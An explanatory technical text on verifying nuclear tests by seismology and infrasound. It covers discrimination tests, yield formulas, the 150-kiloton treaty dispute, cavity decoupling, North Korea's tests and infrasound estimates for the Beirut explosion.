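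A perfectly even explosion in uniform rock would produce no S waves. Real explosions produce some, because P waves partly turn into S waves at the surface and at boundaries between rocks. The blast can also release stress stored in the rock. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) says this adds surface waves similar to an earthquake's. Because finding S waves does not rule out an explosion, analysts measure how strong each kind of wave is.

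### Tests for telling explosions from earthquakes

Depth is the simplest test. Some of the P waves from a buried source travel upwards, reflect off the surface and reach a distant station shortly after the direct waves. The delay indicates the depth. In rock that carries P waves at 6 kilometres per second, it is about 3.3 seconds for a source 10 kilometres down. The usual cut-off for ruling out an explosion is 10 kilometres. This leaves room for error, since a depth confidently estimated at more than 5 kilometres should be enough, as Hafemeister notes. Location and depth together were enough to classify over 90% of events in the former Soviet Union as earthquakes.

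A shallow depth is weak evidence of an explosion, because many earthquakes are shallow too. Shallow depths are also hard to measure. For a source 1 kilometre down, the wave reflected from the surface arrives only a third of a second after the direct one, so the two overlap and analysts can't easily separate them. The reflection from a small event may also be lost in the noise. If only a few distant stations recorded the event, a deeper source that started slightly earlier fits the arrival times almost as well as a shallow one.

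Another test compares body-wave magnitude (mb) with surface-wave magnitude (Ms), which measures slow waves that travel along the earth's surface. Explosions produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes of the same mb. Under the data centre's screening rule, as Hafemeister gives it, an event is explosion-like if its mb exceeds its Ms by more than 1. An event with an mb of 5.0 would meet the rule if its Ms were 3.7, but would look like an earthquake if its Ms were 4.6.

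This test is weak for small events because their surface waves are lost in background noise. Hafemeister puts the practical limit at about magnitude 4. An explosion of mb 4 should have an Ms below 3, so it barely produces the surface waves that the test needs. Failing to detect them is some evidence for an explosion, but only if a similar earthquake would have produced measurable waves.

The result can also depend on which agency calculated the magnitude. The National Research Council notes that the US Geological Survey's mb is typically about 0.45 higher than the data centre's for earthquakes, while the two agree for explosions. For example, an earthquake with an Ms of 3.8 and an mb of 4.5 on the data centre's scale has a difference of 0.7, so it passes as an earthquake. On the Geological Survey's scale, its mb would be 4.95, and the same rule would make it look like an explosion.

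For small events, analysts mostly compare P and S waves of the same frequency at stations within about 1,600 kilometres. A high ratio of P to S points to an explosion. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) applies this ratio to North Korea's tests and the small events that followed them, for which a magnitude comparison was unreliable. Between 1 and 15 hertz, the ratio clearly identified North Korea's first test, in October 2006, as an explosion. Hafemeister puts that test at 0.6 kilotons. The National Research Council gives examples of the method working for explosions of only a few tons.

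The rock between the source and the station can distort the ratio of P waves to S waves. Suppose an earthquake's P waves start out half the size of its S waves, a ratio of 0.5. If the rock weakens S waves four times more than P waves, the station records a ratio of 2, which could be mistaken for an explosion's. Analysts correct for this using recordings of earlier earthquakes from the same area, so the test is least reliable in regions with few recordings.

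Having few stations causes a separate problem. An earthquake's P and S waves are stronger in some directions than in others, and a station may lie where the S waves are weak. Averaging over stations in several directions removes most of this effect. With only one or two stations, an unusual P-to-S amplitude ratio may be due only to the stations' locations.

The most complete test is moment-tensor inversion, which works out the forces at the source from the whole recorded waveform. The moment tensor is a symmetric table of three rows and three columns, containing six independent numbers. Along suitably chosen axes, its diagonal has these proportions:

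- explosion: 1, 1, 1 (the source pushes outward along all three axes)
- slip on a fault: 1, 0, −1 (it pushes along one axis and pulls along another)
- stretching along one axis: 2, −1, −1 (it pushes along one axis and pulls along the other two)

The sum of the diagonal shows whether the source changed in volume. It is positive for an explosion, zero for the other two and negative for a collapsing mine. To find the six numbers, analysts use a model of the ground to calculate the signal each force would produce at every station, then look for the combination that best fits the records.

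Real explosions show a mixture of expansion, stretching and fault slip. For North Korea's test of September 2017, *Seismic detection of strong ground motions by MW5.6 North Korean nuclear explosion* finds 53% expansion, 27% stretching along one axis and 20% fault slip. The shares for the test a year earlier were 62%, 32% and 6%. An ordinary earthquake should have an expansion share near zero, so both results are strong evidence for an explosion. The exact percentages are less reliable, because expansion and vertical stretching produce similar slow waves when the source is close to the surface, and a small error in the ground model can move several percentage points from one to the other. The method also needs clear slow waves at stations in several directions, which a small event seldom provides.

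No single test is completely reliable, as the Office of Technology Assessment stressed. Analysts apply the tests together and rule out more earthquakes at each step, leaving a small number of events that need closer study. For very small events, depth, surface waves and the moment tensor are often all unavailable, so the judgement may depend on the P-to-S ratio at one or two stations.

### Why a nuclear explosion looks like a chemical one

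None of these tests for telling explosions from earthquakes can also tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Seismic waves depend on how suddenly and strongly the source pushes on the rock, and both kinds of explosion push outward almost instantly. Ringdal (1989) wrote that no seismic method could reliably distinguish small nuclear explosions from chemical explosions of similar yield.

Mining blasts often have a recognisable pattern. Miners break rock efficiently by dividing a large charge into many small ones and firing them in sequence. The Office of Technology Assessment describes bursts about 0.2 seconds apart. Waves from bursts with that spacing reinforce each other at 5 hertz and its multiples, so the recorded spectrum has regular peaks. These peaks are good evidence of an ordinary mine blast, but their absence does not show that an explosion was nuclear, because a company can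 also fire a chemical charge all at once.

Firing charges in sequence also makes mine blasts look smaller. American mines fire about 30 shots of more than 50 tons every day and several of around a kiloton each month, according to the National Research Council. In the former Soviet Union, firing in sequence typically reduced the seismic signal by a factor of 30 to 100 compared with a single explosion, so distant networks do not detect most mine blasts. At a few mines the reduction was only about threefold, and researchers suggested these mines might need special attention under a test ban.

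A large yield estimated from seismic data can still make a chemical explosion less plausible. A single chemical explosion of 100 kilotons would take about 100,000 tonnes of explosive, which would be very hard to assemble unnoticed.

### From magnitude to yield

The formula used earlier for India's tests has the general form

mb = a + b log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons. Seismologists find a and b from explosions whose yields they know. The constant a describes how well the ground carries P waves. The National Research Council gives 4.45 for the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, 4.30 for Novaya Zemlya and 4.05 for Nevada. The Semipalatinsk figure also applies at Lop Nor in China, where it affects yield estimates for the disputed event of June 2020.

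The slope b is 0.75 for most past tests above a kiloton, partly because testers bury larger devices deeper, where the same energy produces somewhat smaller waves. For explosions at a fixed depth, b is 1.

Rearranging the formula gives the yield:

Y = 10^[(mb − a) / b]

The values of a for Nevada and Semipalatinsk differ by 0.4. An error of that size in a makes the calculated yield wrong by a factor of 10^(0.4 / 0.75), or about 3.4. A 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk has an mb of about 6.08. The table shows the yield an analyst would calculate from that magnitude with different values of a.

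| Value of a | Calculated yield |
|---|---|
| 4.45 (Semipalatinsk) | 150 kilotons |
| 4.25 (halfway between the two sites) | 277 kilotons |
| 4.05 (Nevada) | 512 kilotons |

The rock deep below the sites causes the difference. Nevada lies in a young, geologically active region, where hot and possibly partly molten rock absorbs P waves. Semipalatinsk stands on old, cold rock that transmits them well. American scientists had recognised the problem by the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, where the ground also transmits P waves well. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, nearly four times the actual figure.

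Even with the right constants, individual readings scatter. In the 1970s American analysts quoted an uncertainty of a factor of 2, which meant that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In magnitude terms that is only about 0.23 either way. Analysts can reduce this scatter by combining different kinds of waves. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor K, their combined factor is

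F = e^[(ln K) / √Z]

Combining two independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of 2, reduces the uncertainty in the yield to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. But this only reduces random error. A wrong value of *a* shifts every P-wave yield estimate for a site in the same direction, so averaging more tests and stations doesn't correct it.

### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

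In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. They intended to check each other's tests mainly with seismic data. Under the treaty, they would also exchange the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct area, which would have helped to determine the value of *a*. But that exchange was due only after ratification, and the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990.

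Both countries nevertheless began observing the limit in April 1976. The American Air Force soon reported Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that it had to correct for the difference between the sites, but chose a correction about half as large as the seismic data suggested so that it would be unlikely to underestimate a Soviet test. From 1981 to 1990 American governments repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

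The Air Force's constants are classified, but the table above shows roughly what a half-sized correction would do. A Soviet test at exactly 150 kilotons would appear to be about 277 kilotons, nearly twice the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, likewise blamed the accusations on a failure to account properly for the geology.

Critics of the treaty drew the opposite conclusion from the same correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and that it turned apparent 300-kiloton tests into legal ones. It said that within a year the Soviets were testing at levels that again seemed to be about twice the limit. But the half-sized correction would also have produced this pattern if the Soviets had moved up to the limit. An uncorrected reading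 of 300 kilotons corresponds to a true yield of about 88 kilotons with the published constants, and a test at the 150-kiloton limit would still have looked almost twice that size after the half-sized correction.

Officials also treated the factor-of-2 uncertainty as room for cheating. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine replied that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of giving a reading of 150 or lower, and an equal chance of giving one above 600. The chance that three such tests would all appear legal was only about 1 in 64,000. This is a good answer if the errors are random and independent. It would not have reassured anyone who thought the site correction was too large, because that error would have made every test look smaller than it was.

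The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. About the same number of American tests appeared to break the limit under the same methods. If a country tests exactly at the limit, about half its tests should give readings above it. The statistical studies that the office reviewed concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. These judgements depended on the right correction for Semipalatinsk, which additional distant recordings could not settle. Van der Vink and Paine's later account is not fully independent support, since van der Vink had directed the office's study.

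### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test sites, with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom upwards. Instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens, which shows how fast the shock wave expands. Lamb explains that the shock wave's initial speed increases with the yield.

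The method has its own uncertainties. For a yield near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between the device and the cable changes the result by about 50 kilotons. The analyst also has to choose which few thousandths of a second of data to use. For Piledriver, an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, one interval gave estimates averaging 110 kilotons, and a shorter one gave estimates averaging 60. Engineers knew which interval to prefer because they had data from earlier tests in similar rock. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX above 50 kilotons, in rock of a kind that American testers already knew.

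In 1988 the two countries tried the method together in the Joint Verification Experiment, with one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk. Each side could then compare a yield measured on site with the seismic waves recorded far away. One such explosion is enough to estimate the site constant:

a = mb − b log₁₀ Y

With b at 0.75, an uncertainty factor of 1.3 in the on-site yield makes a uncertain by only about 0.09. The American correction was half the size it should have been, which left an error of about 0.2. A single explosion could therefore show that the correction was too small, although several would give a more reliable value.

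According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. American officials said the yield was clearly below the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet instruments far from Nevada had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. TASS had an obvious interest in the story, but the gap of 10 to 16% is well within the uncertainty claimed for either method.

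The Soviet explosion followed on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined its body waves and surface waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons. They used calibration curves from before the experiment, so they had not adjusted the seismic method to fit the on-site result.

In 1989, a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A Norwegian array had recorded four of the more recent ones, and the strength of their waves matched the announced yields to within a factor of 1.3. The sample is small and the yields came from the Soviet side, but the result agrees with the Office of Technology Assessment's earlier conclusion that well-calibrated seismology would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

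In its February 1990 compliance report, the Bush administration stopped describing violations as "likely" and referred only to what past evidence had suggested. Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules on 1 June, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September.

### Muffling an explosion in a cavity

The yield formula assumes good contact between the explosion and the rock. A normal underground explosion melts and crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it permanently outward, which produces large seismic waves. If the device sits in a large enough cavity, most of its energy goes into heating and compressing the gas inside, and the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back. This effect, called decoupling, makes the seismic waves smaller, and the decoupling factor is how many times smaller they are.

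A common rule for cavity size is the Latter criterion, which says that the pressure on the walls should be no more than half the weight of the overlying rock per unit of area:

P ≤ 0.5 ρgh

Here ρ is the density of the rock, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the depth. In salt at 828 metres, the limit is about 90 times atmospheric pressure. The pressure depends on energy divided by volume, so the volume needed rises in proportion to the yield. For 1 kiloton in salt a kilometre down, the National Research Council gives a radius of about 25 metres, or a volume of about 65,000 cubic metres. Ten kilotons would need ten times that volume.

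Only one nuclear test has come close to full decoupling. In 1964 the United States conducted the 5.3-kiloton Salmon test in a salt dome in Mississippi. Two years later it conducted the 0.38-kiloton Sterling test in the cavity Salmon had left, which had a radius of about 17 metres. The decoupling factor was about 72. Pressure on the cavity walls exceeded the Latter criterion by a factor of 1.8, which suggests that the criterion is somewhat cautious. A later reanalysis concluded that a larger cavity would not have raised the decoupling factor much.

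A larger Soviet experiment, at Azgir in Kazakhstan in 1976, muffled the explosion less. The explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons took place in a salt cavity 74 metres across, which a 64-kiloton explosion of magnitude 6.06 had created five years earlier. Both took place at the same depth, so b is 1, and an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in direct contact with the salt should have had a magnitude of about 5.2. The recorded magnitude was 4.06, so the cavity had weakened the waves by a factor of only 12 to 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded them.

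Computer models adjusted to fit Sterling predicted a decoupling factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir. This was an overestimate, because the cavity was too small for the yield and the models underestimated how quickly decoupling is lost when the pressure is too high. A state planning a secret test would face the same risk, since decoupling could largely fail if its device released more energy than planned.

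Decoupling works less well at high frequencies. In calculations for 10 kilotons, waves from a normal explosion weaken above about 2 hertz, while those from a decoupled one do not weaken until about 12.5 hertz, so the difference in strength between them narrows.

Rock limits the cavities an evader can build to hide a test. Salt is the easiest to excavate because it dissolves in water. Dissolving each cubic metre takes about seven cubic metres of fresh water, so a cavity for a 1-kiloton test would need about 460,000 cubic metres of water and leave a similar volume of brine to dispose of. Air-filled salt cavities tend to be unstable below roughly 900 to 1,300 metres, and a shallower cavity has to be larger to contain the explosion. Using a cavity left by an earlier explosion avoids the digging, but that explosion must have been 14 to 20 times larger than the test the cavity can hide, and monitoring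 agencies already know where the suitable ones are.

Hard rock is more widespread but harder to excavate, and its cracks make it less predictable. Chemical explosions in hard rock have produced decoupling factors of about 20 to 40. In *Further Studies of the Seismic Characteristics of Russian Explosions in Cavities*, Murphy, Kitov and colleagues (1996) analysed Soviet tests from 1960 in a limestone mine in Kirghizia. In one pair of tests, a 1-ton charge in a cavity with a radius of 2.88 metres produced ground movements about ten times smaller than a similar charge packed into the rock. They also found that long, narrow cavities weakened low-frequency waves as much as round ones did, which would make construction easier for an evader.

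The National Research Council objects that a long cavity has more wall for the same volume and so meets more cracks. Gas can leak through them, and in hard rock the cracks do not reseal. A decoupled explosion does not melt the rock around it as a normal one does, so methods developed to contain ordinary tests are little help. Gas can also escape during a deliberate clean-up. After Mill Yard, a small American cavity test in 1985, workers clearing the tunnel released 5.9 curies of radioactive material into the air.

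Experts disagree about how large a test a state could hide. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment reported estimates ranging from 1 to 10 kilotons for the smallest yield that a good network inside the Soviet Union could monitor. A 2002 American review, summarised by the National Research Council, concluded that a state could not be confident of hiding more than 1 or 2 kilotons. The council's seismologists later argued that fully decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kilotons were not credible for the countries that most concerned the United States.

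Detection is less certain below that range. A fully decoupled 1-kiloton test at Azgir would have had a magnitude of about 2.4, a full unit below the monitoring network's 2007 threshold for the region, so detection would depend on having sensitive stations nearby. The evidence on decoupling is also thin, since no country is known to have fired a nuclear device in a cavity made by mining salt. This makes analysts less sure of finding a hidden test, but it also gives an evader little basis for predicting the size of its signal.

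### North Korea's test of September 2017

North Korea said that its sixth nuclear test, on 3 September 2017, was of a hydrogen bomb for a long-range missile. Hours earlier, it had described a weapon with an adjustable yield of tens to hundreds of kilotons. The test was large enough to detect easily, and the seismic evidence for an explosion was strong, but early estimates of the yield ranged from about 50 kilotons in South Korea to 160 in Japan. NORSAR first estimated 120 kilotons and later raised its figure to 250.

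Much of the spread in yield estimates comes from differences in the reported magnitude. South Korea's weather agency gave a magnitude of 5.7, the CTBTO 6.1 and the US Geological Survey 6.3. The National Research Council treats North Korea as a region that carries seismic waves about as well as Semipalatinsk does. With the constant *a* set to 4.45, those three magnitudes correspond to about 46, 158 and 293 kilotons. The estimate also depends on *a*, which would have to be about 4.30 for a magnitude of 6.1 to give 250 kilotons.

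Burial depth is harder to allow for. The weight of overlying rock resists the outward push of an explosion, so a deeper device needs a larger yield to produce the same magnitude. The National Research Council estimates that unusual depth reduced the magnitudes at Azgir by about 0.2. If depth had the same effect in North Korea, the estimate of 158 kilotons would rise to about 290. A large, deep explosion and a smaller, shallower one can therefore produce nearly the same P waves. Seismic data alone could not show which had occurred in North Korea, because the reflection from the surface arrived too soon after the direct wave to be distinguished from it.

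Satellite radar provided a separate measurement. Analysts compare radar images from repeated passes over the same place to find how the ground has moved. Hafemeister reported in 2007 that radar could measure subsidence of 2 to 5 millimetres and sometimes locate a 1-kiloton test to within 100 metres. Wang and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that the 2017 explosion moved the ground on the mountain above it horizontally by up to 3.5 metres and caused about half a metre of subsidence.

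The pattern of ground movement helps to narrow down the depth, because a shallow source moves a small area strongly while a deeper one spreads the movement more widely. Wang and colleagues' best fit was a depth of 450 metres and a yield of 191 kilotons. The radar images were taken days apart, so they recorded all the ground movement in between, including a collapse about eight and a half minutes after the explosion. Seismometers recorded the collapse as a separate event, which helped the researchers distinguish its effects from those of the explosion. Their yield estimate still depends on a model of how the rock responded, so the radar data narrowed the range of possible yields but did not give an exact figure.

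A yield of roughly 100 to 300 kilotons fits North Korea's claim of a powerful weapon. It makes a hydrogen bomb more plausible, because most states reached such yields with fusion. It does not prove that North Korea's weapon used fusion, because the United States exploded a 500-kiloton bomb in 1952 that relied on fission alone.

### The hydrogen bomb announcement of January 2016

On 6 January 2016 North Korea announced a successful hydrogen bomb test. Seismic data confirmed an explosion at its test site at the announced time. The CTBTO gave a magnitude of about 4.8, which corresponds to a yield of about 3 kilotons with the Semipalatinsk constants.

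Comparing the January 2016 test with that of September 2017 gives a somewhat larger estimate if both devices lay at the same depth. In that case b is 1, and the later explosion's magnitude, 1.3 units higher, implies a yield about 20 times larger. Taking 158 kilotons for 2017 makes the 2016 test about 8 kilotons. If North Korea buried the larger device deeper, as is usual, b is 0.75, the ratio rises to about 54, and the estimate for 2016 falls back to about 3 kilotons.

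Either figure is strong evidence against a successful full-scale hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a separate fusion stage, because such weapons normally yield far more. But North Korea might have used "hydrogen bomb" to mean a fission device boosted with a little fusion fuel, which can have a yield of a few kilotons. An ordinary fission bomb or a two-stage weapon whose second stage failed can also have a yield that small, and all three would have pushed on the rock in much the same way.

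North Korea's February 2013 test, which it had announced as an atomic bomb, had a magnitude of 4.9. A repeat of that test would therefore have produced about the same signal as the one recorded in 2016.

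## Predicting how sound carries through a changing atmosphere

The atmosphere changes by the hour, so analysts who use infrasound to check a claimed explosion in the air or on the ground have to work out whether the sound should have reached a station on that day and in that direction. The rock under a test site, by contrast, stays the same for years, so one well-measured explosion can calibrate it for later ones.

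### When sound returns to the ground

Sound travels faster in warmer air, and wind along its path speeds it up or slows it down. The effective sound speed combines the two:

c = √(γRT) + v cos θ

The square root is the speed of sound in still air, where T is the absolute temperature, R the gas constant for air and γ the ratio of its specific heats, about 1.4. The wind speed is v, and θ is the angle between the wind and the path to the station, so v cos θ is the wind speed along the path.

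Sound bends towards air in which it travels more slowly, so it curves back to the ground if it meets a layer where its effective speed is higher than at the surface. Suppose sound travels at 340 metres per second at the ground. At the stratopause, a fairly warm layer about 50 kilometres up, it would travel at 329 metres per second in still air, but a wind of 50 metres per second is blowing there.

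For a station downwind, the effective speed at the stratopause is 329 + 50 = 379 metres per second. This is faster than the 340 at the ground, so sound that leaves the ground at up to about 26° above the horizontal bends back down. For a station upwind, the effective speed is 329 − 50 = 279, and the sound keeps going up. The upwind station can therefore record nothing because of the wind, even if there was an explosion.

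Sound that returns from the stratopause can bounce off the ground and repeat the trip for thousands of kilometres, in a channel called a duct. Strong winds or warm layers nearer the ground can form a lower duct. A much higher one forms in the thermosphere, where the air is hot enough to turn sound back whatever the wind, although the thin air absorbs much of the sound. In *Bolide infrasound signal morphology and yield estimates*, Wilson, Silber and colleagues (2025) used average speeds over the ground of 310 to 330 metres per second for the lowest duct, 280 to 310 for the stratosphere and 180 to 280 for the thermosphere. At those speeds, a station 3,000 kilometres away should receive the stratospheric signal within a window of about 17 minutes, and the thermospheric signal could arrive at any time in the next 100 minutes.

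The explosion in the port of Beirut on 4 August 2020 showed how much a station's direction from the source matters. In summer the stratospheric wind there blows from the east. *Yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion* (Pilger, Gaebler and colleagues, 2021) reports detections at five IMS infrasound stations, in Tunisia, Germany, Ivory Coast, the Azores and Cape Verde. All five lie west of Beirut, from Germany in the north-west to Ivory Coast in the south-west, and the farthest was 6,240 kilometres away. Stations where the effective sound speed aloft was less than 98% of its value at the ground recorded nothing. These non-detections had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the stations would have recorded nothing with or without an explosion.

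A station closer to an explosion can also miss sound that a more distant one records. Sound that travels up to the stratosphere and back passes over a shadow zone, which usually extends about 200 kilometres from the source. Sound from the Beirut explosion first came down over Cyprus, 200 to 300 kilometres away, and shook the ground enough for every seismometer on the island to record it. A station at half that distance could have missed it.

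Meteors provide a larger sample. Ronac Giannone and Silber (2026), in *The Role of Source Geometry and Atmospheric Propagation*, searched IMS records for 623 bolides, which are large meteors that release explosive amounts of energy, and found infrasound from 311. American satellites had reported all 623, so the search found no signal from about half of these known events. This rate does not apply to explosions on the ground, because the steepness of a meteor's path affected detection more than the state of the atmosphere did. Wind still clearly affected the signals from individual meteors. After one over Arizona in June 2016, Wilson and colleagues measured about 0.4 pascals at a station 368 kilometres to the east, but 2.5 to 3 pascals at stations more than 500 kilometres to the west.

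### From a weather profile to a chance of detection

To predict a signal, analysts start with a profile of temperature and wind at each height. Weather centres combine balloon, aircraft and satellite measurements into an analysis of the atmosphere. The European centre's analysis reaches about 75 kilometres. Above that, analysts often rely on a climatology, which gives the typical wind for the date and place, not the actual wind. Even a good profile may be for the wrong time. Wilson and colleagues used one for 12:00 to model a meteor that arrived at 10:56, and they note that such profiles miss changes that take only minutes.

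The next step is to calculate the sound's path. In ray tracing, a computer traces many rays from the source, bends each one according to the effective sound speed, and keeps those that reach the station. This quickly gives the arrival times, directions and heights of the possible paths. But ray tracing ignores wavelength, which is about 1.7 kilometres for a sound wave with a period of 5 seconds. It therefore predicts complete silence in a shadow zone, although real waves spread and scatter into it.

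The parabolic equation is a simplified form of the wave equation that includes this spreading. It is solved by calculating the pressure at every height close to the source, then moving outwards in small steps, usually one frequency at a time. This predicts amplitudes better than ray tracing does, but takes longer. It leaves out sound that scatters back towards the source and is less accurate for steep paths. The usual version also treats the path as a flat vertical slice, so it ignores crosswinds that push the sound sideways. Neither method, in its ordinary form, covers the strong shock wave near the explosion, which needs its own model.

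Crosswinds matter most for location, because they change the direction the sound seems to come from. Pilger and colleagues corrected for them, but their best location from IMS infrasound stations was still 44 kilometres from the port of Beirut. They also found that the sound reached the Azores and Ivory Coast about 15 minutes later than their model predicted. Researchers can use such errors to improve the atmospheric profile. *Assimilation of atmospheric infrasound data to constrain tropospheric and stratospheric winds* (2020) describes how to correct wind estimates using the sideways shift in sound from known explosions.

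All these profiles leave out small ripples in the wind. Many are gravity waves, which form when air pushed upwards, for example by a mountain, sinks back and overshoots. Silber and Brown (2014), in *Optical Observations of Meteors Generating Infrasound*, added random ripples of realistic sizes to the wind profile and traced the rays again. The effects were small, but some ripples opened paths from a meteor to a station where the average atmosphere had none. A single smooth profile can therefore wrongly predict that no sound will reach a station.

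The remedy is to run the model many times with different versions of the atmosphere. The second part of *Optical Observations of Meteors Generating Infrasound* does this for five meteors, calculating the signal's amplitude and period in 500 versions of the atmosphere for each. For an alleged explosion, an analyst can count how many runs produce a signal large enough to detect. If 340 of 500 do, a real explosion would have a 68% chance of being detected and a 32% chance of being missed. The same runs show how widely the amplitude could vary.

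These probabilities are only as good as the range of atmospheres in the runs. If all 500 runs use the same wrong main wind, their results can be close to one another and still be wrong. Analysts should therefore treat the main wind as unknown, varying it as well as the ripples and averaging over the results.

### Wind and ocean noise

Infrasound stations work at night and through cloud, as *Perspectives and challenges in bolide infrasound processing and interpretation* (2024) points out. They work much less well in wind, because gusts and eddies cause pressure changes at the sensor that can be larger than a distant explosion's signal. Eddies differ over short distances, so engineers reduce the noise by connecting each sensor to many air inlets spread over several metres. A forest also helps by sheltering the station from wind.

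Noise at a station can matter as much as the path the sound takes. In an invented example, model runs predict a typical amplitude of 0.2 pascals, and about two-thirds of them fall within a factor of 2 of that. The station would have a 98% chance of detecting the explosion on a calm night, when a signal of 0.05 pascals is enough, but only a 16% chance on a windy afternoon, when it takes 0.4 pascals. An analyst therefore needs the noise record for the hour in question before treating the lack of a detection as evidence.

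The ocean produces a different kind of noise, real infrasound called microbaroms. They form where waves of similar length travel in opposite directions, which makes the sea surface push on the air at twice the waves' frequency. Microbaroms are strongest at periods of around 5 seconds. The main period of the Beirut signal was 4.6 seconds in Tunisia and Germany and 5.4 seconds in Ivory Coast, so a filter that removed ocean noise would also remove much of the signal from an explosion of about a kiloton.

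Microbaroms also reach every sensor in an array as an orderly wave, so adding the sensors' records does not cancel them as it cancels wind noise. Analysts distinguish them from an explosion mainly by direction and duration, because storms at sea produce microbaroms for days. If a station was recording distant microbaroms from the direction of the alleged explosion, a duct was probably open, and the lack of an explosion signal is stronger evidence against the claim.

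### Estimating yield from pressure

Close to an explosion, the pressure of the blast depends mainly on distance divided by the cube root of the yield, so an explosion with eight times the yield produces the same pressure at twice the distance. *A Comparison of Fireball Luminous Efficiency Models using Acoustic Records* (2024) sets out this rule, with a correction for height.

Thousands of kilometres away, the wind has strengthened or weakened the signal, and analysts have to correct for it. A common method comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The results that Pilger and colleagues obtained with it for Beirut fit the proportion

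W ∝ R² × P^1.4 × 10^(−0.026v)

where W is the yield, R the distance, P the measured pressure and v the stratospheric wind towards the station in metres per second. A tailwind makes the signal stronger, so the more tailwind the analyst assumes, the smaller the explosion needed to explain the same pressure.

An error of 20 metres per second in the wind changes the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.026 × 20), or about 3.3. For a 1-kiloton explosion, the analyst would estimate 0.3 kilotons if they assumed 20 metres per second too much tailwind, and 3.3 kilotons if they assumed 20 too little.

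Errors of nearly this size occur in practice. For the path from Beirut to Tunisia, a climatology gave a wind of 25.1 metres per second, which led to an estimated yield of 1.05 kilotons. The European weather analysis gave 42.3 metres per second, which reduced the estimate to 0.38 kilotons. Pilger and colleagues preferred the climatology, although it is less precise, because Los Alamos had fitted its formula using typical winds. That is reasonable, but the choice raised their three-station average from 0.54 to 0.86 kilotons.

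The wind correction did not make the stations agree either. The Tunisian and German stations are almost the same distance from Beirut, but the pressure was 0.48 pascals in Tunisia and 0.12 in Germany. After correction with the climatological wind, the German reading implied a yield of 0.22 kilotons, about a fifth of the Tunisian result.

### Estimating yield from the length of the wave

Larger explosions also produce longer waves. The American Air Force used nuclear tests recorded 1,300 to 8,500 kilometres away to relate a signal's main period T, in seconds, to the yield in kilotons:

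log₁₀(W / 2) = 3.34 log₁₀ T − 2.58

For the Tunisian and German stations, where T was 4.6 seconds, this gives 0.86 kilotons. The two stations agree because the wind changes a signal's period much less than its pressure. In *Multi-parameter constraints on empirical infrasound period-yield relations for bolides* (2025), Silber, Trigo-Rodríguez and colleagues consider period the more reliable guide for this reason. But the estimated yield rises steeply with the period, so measuring the period 10% too long makes the estimate about 37% too high.

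The choice of formula matters even more. Silber, Trigo-Rodríguez and colleagues list a dozen published or new formulas. For a period of 4.6 seconds, those fitted to nuclear tests of the relevant size give 0.5 to 0.9 kilotons, while those fitted to meteors give 0.8 to 2.8 kilotons. Meteors release their energy high up and along a path, so formulas fitted to them are a poor choice for an explosion on the ground.

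### Two equal explosions in New Mexico

Silber, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Observational Evidence for Wind-Driven Low-Pass Filtering of Infrasound at Short Range*, tested whether wind can change the period too. They set off two 10-ton chemical explosions at the same place in New Mexico, on 8 May and 16 October 2024, with charges that differed by only about 2 kilograms. Each time, 31 sensors recorded the sound from 2.7 to 22.3 kilometres away. One line of sensors ran roughly north-north-east and another west-south-west. Weather balloons measured the wind.

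In October the wind was weak, and the two lines recorded similar periods. In May the wind aloft exceeded 40 metres per second and blew with the sound along the first line and against it along the other. Within 15 kilometres, the average period was 0.57 seconds downwind and 0.78 seconds upwind. If the wind had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 70 trials. The upwind periods were probably longer because the headwind bent the sound upwards, and scattering and absorption then removed more of the short waves than of the long ones.

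The difference in period disappeared when the researchers averaged over all distances, with 0.76 seconds downwind and 0.78 upwind. The layout of the sensors is enough to explain this, though the researchers suggest that other effects may hide the difference farther out. Periods grew with distance, and the downwind sensors were on average more than twice as far from the explosion as the upwind ones. At nearly equal distances, the downwind period was about half as long, with 0.55 seconds at a downwind sensor 8.8 kilometres away and 1.06 seconds at an upwind one 8.5 kilometres away.

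Applied to the two averages within 15 kilometres, the Air Force formula would give a yield 2.9 times as large from the upwind sensors as from the downwind ones, for the same explosion. The formula is meant for much longer distances, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the error. The study also covers just one day in each season, so it cannot show how often such winds occur. It shows that period depends on the weather as well as the yield, and that the error can make an explosion look larger than it was.

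### Comparing estimates for Beirut

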